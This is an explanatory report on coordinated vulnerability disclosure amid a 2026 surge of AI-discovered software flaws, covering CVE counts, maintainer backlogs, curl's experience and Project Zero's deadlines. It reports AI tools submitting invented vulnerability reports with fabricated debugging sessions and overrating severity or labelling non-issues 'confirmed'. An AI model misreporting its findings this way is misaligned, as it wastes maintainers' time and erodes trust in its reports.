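# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure when AI finds software flaws at scale

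## How software flaws are reported and fixed, and how AI has changed the volume

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not permit, such as reading private files or running commands on someone else's machine. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way of handling one. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and then publishes it. Companies, volunteers and public agencies all take part, more from custom than because the law requires it.

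The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, from about 48,000 in all of 2025 to over 100,000 by mid-November. AI systems that search code for flaws are probably the main reason, though the evidence is less direct than headlines suggest.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Fernpack, an invented example, is a small open-source library that unpacks compressed files, and two volunteers look after it. On Monday 2 March 2026, a security researcher runs an AI tool on its code. The tool flags a spot where a file with a false length in its header makes Fernpack write past the end of its memory. The researcher is the *finder*, a role that a company or an AI system can also fill. She builds a file that triggers the flaw, confirms that it crashes the program, and on 6 March writes to the two volunteers, who are Fernpack's *maintainers*. (For a commercial product, she would write to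 the *vendor*.) She attaches the file and says she will publish her findings on 4 June, after the customary 90 days, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

Nobody answers, because the address on the project's page is dead. On 20 March she turns to a *coordinator*, an organization that connects people who find flaws with people who can fix them. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff find a working address. They also know several companies that build Fernpack into their products, and can warn them. On 27 March the maintainers reproduce the crash.

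On 10 April a *CVE Numbering Authority*, or CNA, reserves an identifier for the flaw so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The identifier is "CVE-2026-" followed by a string of digits. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a program that dates from 1999, according to the US standards institute NIST. The MITRE Corporation maintains the program, and the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. Both MITRE and the CNAs, which are vendors and research groups in many countries, assign identifiers.

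On 19 May the maintainers release Fernpack 4.2.1, which fixes the flaw, and the CNA publishes the *CVE record*, which lists the identifier, a description and the affected versions. A week later the *National Vulnerability Database* (NVD), which NIST runs, adds a severity score and a machine-readable product name, so that scanning tools can match the record to the software on a computer. These additions often take longer than a week because the NVD has a backlog.

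People who run Fernpack without knowing it are still exposed. One maker of backup appliances includes the library in its product, so it is *downstream* of Fernpack (and Fernpack is *upstream* of it). Its engineers test the new version and ship an update on 2 June. A hospital that owns one of the appliances (the *operator*) installs the update on 16 June, during its monthly maintenance window.

The hospital installed the fix 102 days after the flaw was reported. Only a handful of people knew about the flaw for the first 74 days. It was public for the remaining 28, when an attacker could compare Fernpack 4.2.0 with 4.2.1 to see exactly what had changed while the hospital still ran the old code. The finder's work took four days. An AI tool can cut that to an hour, but this doesn't shorten the 102 days between report and installation.

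### Why the private report comes first

Finders and vendors arrived at this arrangement after trying the alternatives. Through the 1980s and much of the 1990s, finders who reported a flaw to a vendor often heard nothing back. Vendors had little reason to hurry to fix a flaw the public didn't know about, and customers could not protect themselves from it. Some finders reacted by publishing full details immediately, often with working attack code. The best-known place to do this was the Bugtraq mailing list, which started in 1993. Publishing got vendors' attention, but it also gave attackers a working method before a patch existed.

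Coordinated disclosure is a trade between the two sides. The finder gives up speed, and risks losing the credit if someone else publishes during the wait. The vendor gives up control of the calendar, because publication will come at some point whether or not it suits the company. (For years people called this "responsible disclosure". Microsoft pushed for "coordinated" in 2010, partly because the older name implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.)

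Users also bear a risk they weren't asked to accept, because for weeks they run software that a few strangers know to be unsafe. The justification is that attackers don't know about the flaw either, so keeping it secret until a patch is ready does users little harm and spares them an attack with no patch available. That argument weakens as the chance grows that someone else will find the same flaw during the wait. That chance is presumably higher now that thousands of people can point similar AI tools at the same public code than it was when the custom developed.

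### From 48,000 records a year to more than 100,000

CVE records are the closest thing to a measure of the load on this system. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts them by publication date, using the CVE Program's own files. The totals below are sums of its monthly figures.

| Year | CVE records published | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
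| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

October 2026 alone brought 17,001 records, more than the whole of 2020.

Other counters get slightly different totals, but the differences don't affect what follows. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 for the year by the afternoon of 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Google's threat analysts recorded a smaller rise, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*), while Epoch AI's figures for those two months are 4,275 and 12,252.

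By the official severity ratings, serious flaws have increased almost as fast as the total. The two highest severity classes made up 48% of the records in Epoch AI's data in January and 46% in November, so the monthly number of serious flaws rose from about 2,000 to about 8,000. These ratings come mostly from the CNAs, many of which rate their own products. A high rating does not mean that anyone will attack the flaw, and only about one in a hundred flaws is ever used in an attack.

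Forecasters badly underestimated the number of records for 2026. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) published a median forecast of 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). FIRST also said that 70,000 to 100,000 was entirely possible. The count passed the median in early September, and at November's pace of about 570 records a day, it will pass the top of the interval before Christmas.

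Later forecasts used newer data and were still too low. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, retrained a model on data through the end of April and forecast 65,632 records for the year, including 5,784 in October. The actual October count was almost three times that. (Gamblin gives FIRST's February forecast as 43,757, well below the median that SecureWorld reported.) Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that in late September, with more than 67,000 records already published, the expert projection for the year was 96,000. The count passed that projection in less than two months. Gamblin had warned that the weak point of such models is their assumption that organizations will keep publishing the way they have been.

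The increase may be slowing. November's total was only 1% above October's, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, said in early November that he saw signs of a peak in the surge of AI-prompted patches. But one flat month is weak evidence of a slowdown, and November's total was still the highest on record.

### More discovery, or more numbering?

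A CVE record is created when someone finds a flaw and someone else decides to number it. The number of records can therefore rise even if people find no more flaws than before. Organizations can start numbering flaws they used to fix quietly, or new CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can start covering software that nobody covered before.

The Linux kernel is the standard example of how numbering practice can raise the CVE count. Its developers became a CVE Numbering Authority in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes that they had copied back into older versions of the kernel. They reason that "any bug could be a security bug" and accept that some of their identifiers will not correspond to real vulnerabilities, according to jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026). The kernel team was the third-largest publisher of CVE records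 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Linux led all vendors with 2,308, according to a tally by the kernel maintainer who posts as gregkh. He wants other vendors to number their flaws as fully instead of choosing which flaws to submit. If they did, the count would jump again without any software having become less safe.

The same post on jericho.blog warns against reading much into any single year. By its figures, the annual count rose by more than 6,000 from 2020 to 2021, causing general alarm, and then fell by 591 the next year. Epoch AI's file shows no such fall, so even the direction of a year's change can depend on who is counting.

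Growth in the number of CNAs matters less than one might expect. The rise was modest. There were more than 400 in 2024 and more than 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). Some of the growth only moves work between organizations. Gamblin found that MITRE's output fell by 29% in early 2026 as more vendors assigned identifiers for their own products.

In early May, changes in how CVE identifiers were issued seemed to explain nearly all of their unexpected growth. Gamblin concluded, "This is not a vulnerability explosion," and traced most of the unexpected growth between January and April to two CNAs. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, issued 4,313 identifiers in those months, up from 785 a year earlier. Gamblin attributed the increase to a bigger staff and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck,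 which numbers flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 to 837.

That same month, VulnCheck's own researcher, Garrity (2026), read the GitHub figures differently in *The First CVE Wave*. Garrity quoted GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli as saying that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. Garrity took this as a sign that AI tools had spread across the whole ecosystem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a campaign to assign CVE numbers to old advisories would also affect many projects.

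The monthly total tripled, from 5,649 in April to 17,223 in November, although Gamblin had expected the growth to level off once GitHub had worked through its old advisories.

Individual vendors provide more direct evidence of AI's effect. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and gave selected companies and open-source projects access through a program called Project Glasswing. Mozilla shipped 76 security fixes for its Firefox browser in March and 423 in April, and attributed the increase to its work in the program, as Cyber Daily (2026) reported. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and also credited AI. Oracle patched 1,449 that month, compared with 309 in July 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Google's Chrome browser had 194 CVE records in all of 2025 and 378 by the middle of May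 2026. Garrity suspected that AI had contributed to this increase but could not confirm it, because Google had not said which tools it used.

These established vendors had been numbering their flaws for years, so a change in numbering habits is a less plausible explanation for them than for GitHub. Epoch AI (2026) found that large vendors and major open-source projects together published around 2,500 high- and critical-severity records in July, about five times their highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement.

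The most careful dissent is Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, from the summer of 2026. It tested each of the 100 most prolific CNAs and found a statistically measurable acceleration over the previous 18 months in only 24. It also dated the last general change of pace to October 2022, before AI tools could have had much to do with it. Both findings are useful corrections, but the analysis came out before the steepest part of the climb. It also suggests that an AI-driven increase might show up late in this data because people still have to debate whether each report deserves an identifier, and they can only handle so many.

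### How much of the increase is due to AI

Nobody has a good measurement of how many software flaws AI has found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) points out that CVE records have no standard tag for these flaws. Cloud providers also often fix them on their own servers without requesting a CVE identifier, so those finds don't appear in the records.

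Few vulnerabilities are explicitly credited to AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, or about 3% of Epoch AI's total for those months. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442, about half a percent of the year's records. But Josh Bressers, who works at VulnCheck, told The Register that AI-assisted search is driving "a majority of what we're seeing" (quoted by Cornelißen). Both claims can be right, because the 3% includes only flaws where someone recorded that an AI had helped, and most finders have no reason to record it. Bressers was giving his judgment from inside a company that receives vulnerability reports all day.

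A rough calculation gives some idea of AI's possible share of the records. If 2026 had repeated the 20% growth of 2025, about 53,000 records would have appeared by 5 December. The actual count was about 56,000 higher, and that excess is half of the year's total. (Assuming 40% growth, as in 2024, the excess is about 47,000, or 43%.) So if AI-assisted search accounts for the entire excess, it accounts for roughly half of all the records. GitHub's old advisories must explain some of the excess, which lowers the share, but counting flaws that finders used AI to find and would have found anyway raises it.

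Bressers's "majority" looks about right as a claim about the increase, but doubtful as a claim about every record published in 2026. Either way, the case rests on timing, statements from a few large vendors, and the fact that the numbering explanation doesn't account for much after April.

### Why a backlog grows, and where it goes

Hendrix and Faler collected at least 25 nicknames for the surge in flaws found with AI, from "Vulnpocalypse" to "Patchmageddon". Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a CISA official in charge of vulnerability response, disliked such names, partly because they make the problem sound unsolvable. Whether it can be solved depends largely on whether people can process flaws as fast as they arrive. Microsoft's Elizabeth Eigner told the DEF CON hacker conference in August that flaws arrive "at an AI pace" while people still process them "at a human scale", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

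Each step in the chain behaves like a queue at a counter. Say that *a* reports arrive each week and the staff can handle *c*. As long as *a* stays below *c*, the queue stays short. Once *a* is larger, the queue grows every week and does not stop:

backlog after *t* weeks = (*a* − *c*) × *t*

wait for the newest report = backlog ÷ *c*

Suppose a software project can handle 10 reports a week and normally receives 8. If arrivals rise to 20 a week, the backlog reaches 130 reports after 13 weeks, and a report that arrives then will wait another 13 weeks before anyone opens it. That is 91 days, so a finder who set the customary 90-day deadline would publish before the maintainers had read the report. Arrivals rose by a factor of 2.5, but the delay grew from near zero to 13 weeks, and it will keep growing for as long as reports arrive faster than the project can handle them.

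In this example, the work has two steps, checking reports and repairing flaws. Twenty reports arrive each week, and the team can check 10 and repair 8. The team then gets an AI tool that doubles the speed of checking.

| | Checked per week | Repaired per week | Growth of the checking queue | Growth of the repair queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| With the tool | 20 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

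The team still repairs 8 flaws a week, and the total backlog still grows by 12. The tool has moved the queue from one desk to the next. To shrink the total, the team has to repair faster, receive fewer reports, or decide that some flaws can stay as they are. (The example assumes that every report is genuine. In practice checking also weeds out the bad ones, so faster checking does help somewhat.)

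Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. On 22 May it listed 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched, according to a passage preserved by Openwall (2026). By 2 November the figures were 5,087 and 629. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about 3. The number of unpatched reports rose from roughly 1,500 to 4,500, and at that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them even if Anthropic sent no more. The backlog is probably somewhat smaller than this, since some reports may be false alarms and maintainers can fix a flaw without Anthropic noticing. But Anthropic also had a much longer queue of its own, with 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

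The stage at which flaws pile up matters a good deal because it affects how many people know about them. While a flaw waits to be checked or repaired, it is known only to the finder, a few others and anyone who has found it independently, but by the time a fix is waiting to be installed, the flaw is public. If maintainers and vendors speed up and the hospital with the backup appliance does not, it will get ten updates in a month when its maintenance window has room for three. The other seven flaws will be public but unpatched on the hospital's system, and attackers can use the released patches to locate them.

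## Checking AI findings and reporting them to maintainers

In the Fernpack example, the AI tool flagged a suspicious spot in the code on a Monday, and the finder wrote to the maintainers that Friday. A model's output is only a claim about code, so someone has to check whether it is true, whether it matters and whether anybody has already reported it. The maintainers have to do any of these checks that the finder skips before reporting.

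### From a model's output to a usable report

She starts by reproducing the flaw. The file she builds to crash Fernpack is called a *reproducer*. The maintainers need it to see the flaw for themselves and later to test their repair.

A crash is always a bug, but not always a vulnerability. Fernpack opens files that strangers send, so an attacker could trigger this crash. If the false length could only come from a settings file that the owner writes, the crash would be an ordinary bug. Reviewers often can't tell from the code alone whether a crash is a vulnerability, because that depends on how people use the software and on the guarantees in its documentation.

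Reasonable people disagree about such cases, and resolving the disagreements takes time. In December 2025 the maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, fixed an error in how it matches a website's name to its security certificate. The error mattered only if a user asked for a name starting with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The maintainers called it a bug, but the finder wanted it recorded as a vulnerability with a CVE identifier and appealed to MITRE. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with them.

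The finder of the Fernpack flaw next searches the project's open reports for duplicates and checks its newest code, since someone may already have fixed the flaw. She proposes a severity. If she can, she writes a patch and works out which version introduced the flaw, because the maintainers will have to list the affected versions. Then she sends everything through the project's chosen channel. In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, adds that someone with several findings should first ask how the project wants to receive them. He also asks for an opening paragraph in the finder's own words, and a finder who can't write one doesn't yet understand the flaw.

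### curl: from false reports to too many true ones

curl has an estimated thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, servers and kitchen appliances. In September 2025 its security team had seven members, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Few projects have documented their reports so fully, although most of the record is one maintainer's account.

The first problem was false reports. In early July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) classed about 20% of the year's submissions as "AI slop" and only about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities. The genuine share had been above 15% in earlier years, according to Stenberg's explanation for ending the bug bounty. One AI-written report described a crash in a function that did not exist and included an invented debugging session as evidence. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 20 December 2025,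 the project received twelve submissions in one week that month through HackerOne, a platform for filing reports privately, and confirmed none.

AI tools were already useful to curl by then. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of 17 October 2025, the team had just worked through 809 possible problems found with tools from two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them. That is a modest share, but the companies had presented the items as possible problems, and the team could review them at its own pace.

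curl paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, an arrangement known as a *bug bounty*. Before giving it up, the project asked finders to declare their use of AI, banned offenders and shamed them in public, as Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reported. On 1 February 2026 it stopped paying and moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Submissions fell at first, though Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 February 2026 warned that the change of platform might explain the drop. The team soon decided that GitHub handled private reports badly, and on 1 March it went back to HackerOne, still without payment.

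Around the same time, the reports became good. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's April posts. Stenberg (2026) later wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports had practically disappeared and that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months.

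A good report can still be wrong about whether a flaw is a security problem. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent the project a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team had cut the list to one low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

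The project refused all vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. According to Stenberg's weekly letters of August 2026, the first report arrived half an hour after the project began accepting them again on 3 August, but only seven came that week, and the team confirmed one. If finders had saved up a month of reports at the spring rate, about thirty would have arrived at once.

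The lull was short. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error in curl that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for searching open-source code. It was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Days later, about ten reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026.

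At the end of October, curl enrolled in OSS Scanner itself, and on 5 November it received an automated email that listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The incorrect report had the issue backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Of the other reports that year, only about 43% had turned out to be ordinary bugs. Part of the difference is because curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability.

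### Why an accurate report takes longer

Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), from a talk on 6 October, give the review time as "hours to days per issue" and note that better reports take longer to review. Maintainers can often reject an invented report early, when they look for the function it describes and find that it doesn't exist. For an accurate report, they have to read several hundred lines of repetitive text, run the reproducer, and decide whether the bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Fixing the bug is usually quick, but if it is a vulnerability, they also have to find the version that introduced it, write a public advisory, and discuss all this with the finder.

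The mix of reports can greatly change how much work a team has. Suppose a rejected report takes one hour, an ordinary bug four hours and a vulnerability sixteen, counting everyone involved. With 2026's mix of 15% vulnerabilities, 43% bugs and 42% rejected, 100 reports would take 454 hours. With 2025's mix of 5% vulnerabilities, and counting everything else as rejected, they would take 175 hours.

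| | Reports a week | Hours per report | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 6 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 4.5 | 32 |
| Peak in October 2026 | 70 | 4.5 | 318 |

The number of reports doubles between the first two rows, while the work grows about fivefold. The 2025 figure is somewhat low, because some of that year's reports were ordinary bugs and some false ones took a long time to disprove. The October figure may be too high if many of those reports were duplicates. Still, it comes to 45 hours a week for each of the team's seven members, only some of whom work on curl full time. The May figure fits Stenberg's account that he was spending almost all his working days on security reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

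Maintainers can't escape this by ignoring reports that involve AI, because the flaws are real and attackers can search the same code. curl also has paying customers who expect secure releases. If the project refuses to assign a CVE number to a genuine vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will assign one.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's search of open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, shows the same problem from the finder's side. The May figures below come from *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Anthropic's dashboard as it stood that day. The November figures come from a later version of the dashboard.

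| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Most candidates have never reached a maintainer. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report, and Anthropic says this human work limits how quickly reports go out. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that reporting the rest would take about 2.4 years. The number of unreported candidates has since risen from about 21,400 to 32,900. At the average pace between May and November, reporting them all would take more than four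 years. Many would presumably fail the firms' checks, so the actual time would be shorter.

The 94% in the table and curl's 11% measure different things. The 11% is the share of OSS Scanner's findings in curl that were vulnerabilities. The security firms behind the 94% count a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers consider it outside what their software is supposed to protect against. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 findings, or 91%, were real problems.

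Severity ratings also fall when maintainers review the findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

The low number of patches has drawn the most suspicion. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a short post, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data fishy and objected that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic had offered three explanations in May: most reports were only weeks old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

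By November the first explanation could no longer account for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these are surely false alarms or bugs that maintainers chose not to fix, since most reports were sent unchecked, but overload probably explains much of the rest. Companies that search their own code patch flaws much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, who didn't have to wait for volunteers, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

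The counts of identifiers are harder to reconcile. In May Anthropic counted 88 patched flaws that had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory. In November it counted 733 identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories). That total exceeds the number of patches because one flaw can have both, and because Anthropic counts an identifier even if no patch has shipped. A week later VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs, almost twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. The most likely reason is that VulnCheck looks for public credits to Anthropic anywhere, while the dashboard covers only the company's search of open-source projects.

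Some of the confusion may come from bookkeeping errors. In September, Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the public list behind it showed 202. The list also included 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn, more than the number patched. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the list and that nobody had reviewed it properly.

*Patch the Planet*, a project of OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, reports much smaller numbers because it counts a different kind of work. In its first week, in June, its engineers worked with 19 open-source projects and found hundreds of issues. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* lists 64 proposed code changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37 (58%) within days, and 51 public issues, of which 19 were closed with a fix. The acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with Glasswing's 12% patch rate, because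 many of the changes were new tests, automated security scans or small features, and the tally leaves out most flaws reported privately. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed all eight flaws in a private batch within hours, which suggests that direct help can speed up fixes.

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, had the steepest drop from findings to reported flaws. Over ten months, its AI system generated tens of thousands of findings, which led to 12 CVEs and about a dozen more flaws still in private disclosure, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). The same system found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in two days while Mandiant was helping one client after a break-in, so a low CVE count doesn't mean that a search found little of value.

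### Who should do the checking

**Human review before reporting.** OpenAI and Trail of Bits have an engineer check every security finding before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that even the best models produce many false positives, which would add to backlogs that are already too long. This review is expensive. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours, about a year of one engineer's time, and cost $128,000.

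Review also delays reporting, and other people can find the same flaw in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some maintainers would rather have the raw findings immediately, and Anthropic sends them on request. This suits projects with enough people to sort through the findings. For other projects, it is better for the finder to do the review, because a company with the resources to scan a thousand projects also has the resources to check its findings, which a project run by two volunteers lacks.

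**Automated checks.** Software can already remove most duplicate reports. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools do this well if they compare the lines of code affected in a new report with those in open reports. The need for this is growing because many people run similar models on the same code. Both curl and HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, have received reports of the same flaw several days in a row, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

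Filtering out false alarms and correcting severity is harder. Without instructions, models tend to rate everything as critical. Trail of Bits got much better results where a project had written down what it protects against, what it doesn't, and how it ranks flaws. Writing these instructions takes maintainers some work once and helps with every later report, so it is probably the improvement that takes a small project the least work. The instructions won't catch every mistake. For example, three of the items on the list curl received from Mythos were documented behaviors.

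**A patch with every report.** Stenberg asks finders to include a patch, because even an imperfect one helps the team understand the problem. Trail of Bits treats patches as the main goal, since anyone can file an issue and leave. Requiring them would help less than it might seem, at least at curl, where most of the effort goes into judging the report. A few of the patches from OSS Scanner were almost exactly right, but the maintainers more often had to work out the fix themselves. A strict rule would also turn away people who can find a flaw but can't fix it, and encourage finders to attach whatever code a model produces. curl already gets too much of that code, and in October it limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes that some contributors did not seem to understand.

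A bounty pays people for searching, so there is less reason to offer one when a model does most of the searching. Stenberg also felt that many finders had come to exaggerate trivial flaws and argue over them instead of helping to improve curl. The effect of ending the bounty is hard to isolate because the project changed platforms at the same time and the models improved soon afterwards. False reports almost vanished, but by May reports overall were arriving at twice the previous year's rate, so removing payment does not keep the volume down.

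**Limits on submissions.** The July pause gave curl's maintainers a rest, and several other projects followed their example. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while and reported no emergencies, but said nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. Someone may also find a serious flaw during a pause. If Tong had found the memory error at the start of July instead of in September, the report could have gone unread for a month.

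Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public as soon as they are reported. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The maintainers hope outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Many outsiders already do this with AI tools once curl announces a fix. Publishing early doesn't reduce the work per report, and it gives attackers more time to study each flaw before users can install a fix. Stenberg concedes this and sees no way to avoid it, so curl still keeps reports of high and critical flaws private.

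## Setting a deadline for publication

The finder of the Fernpack flaw told the maintainers in her first message that she would publish on 4 June, whatever they did. A deadline like this gives maintainers a reason to put the repair ahead of other work. It also limits how long users run unsafe software without knowing it. But it puts the same users at greater risk if the date arrives before the fix, because attackers can then read about a flaw that has no patch yet.

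The best-known user of the 90-day deadline is Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for vulnerabilities. Since 2015, it has urged other finders to copy its terms. In November 2026, the team announced that it would cut the deadline to 60 days and then to 30. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would shorten its deadline too.

### How Project Zero's rule changed

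For over a decade, Google's researchers let the vendor choose the publication date. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero therefore set a 90-day limit when it started in 2014, and published sooner if the vendor finished the fix sooner. The limit was mid-range for the time. Google (2015) cited a 45-day policy at CERT, the coordinator in the Fernpack example, and a 120-day policy at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from finders.

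Vendors did get faster. By February 2015 they had fixed 154 of Project Zero's findings, 85% of them within 90 days. Google also reported 95% for flaws both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014, but that figure overstates their speed because it excludes flaws reported in October and still unfixed in February. By 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of flaws within the deadline (Willis, 2020). Nobody ran a comparison without deadlines, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway. Still, Project Zero saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

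The team made most of the later changes in response to complaints. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that could name a release date, after cases such as a fix due in a monthly update two days past the deadline. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days to publish even if the fix came early, so users had 70 days to install a fix released on day 20. Vendors had objected that publishing on the day of the fix left users no time to install it, and some had rushed out narrow patches that attackers could easily get around.

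Willis (2021) found that the reward had not significantly changed how quickly vendors produced patches, and vendors were still complaining about early publication. The team moved to "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 to install it. Willis conceded that defenders would wait longer for the details they use to test patches and detect attacks. He expected to shorten the terms to 84+28 in 2022, but they stayed at 90+30 until November 2026.

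The table shows the day Project Zero would publish the same flaw under each rule. The day-100 column assumes the vendor asked for the grace period if one was available.

| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 83 | Fixed on day 100 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 20 | 83 | 90 | 90 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 20 | 83 | 100 | 90 |
| 2020 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 2021 to November 2026 ("90+30") | 50 | 113 | 120 | 90 |
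| From 13 November 2026 ("Full 90") | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| From 2 February 2027 ("Full 60") | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| From 3 January 2028 ("Full 30") | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives three reasons for the newest rule. AI makes an attacker more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. It also lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding details for a month after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed. Under the new rule, the publication date depends only on when the report was sent, and software can apply the rule.

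A few exceptions remain. Flaws already under attack get a much shorter deadline, normally seven days. Project Zero can publish early if the vendor asks or if others have already published the details, and it may still extend the deadline for hardware in rare cases. (It gave 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors.)

"Full 90" is close to the 2020 rule, which Project Zero dropped after a year because vendors hadn't sped up. The new version may do better because the deadline will shrink. Until then, vendors will notice the loss of the grace period. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the next 14 days. If vendors had worked at the same pace without a grace period, Project Zero would have published those 238 flaws before their fixes were ready.

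### Announcing a flaw without describing it

A deadline applies to the company that receives the report, which is often an upstream supplier. A chip maker can meet the deadline by fixing its driver, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap".

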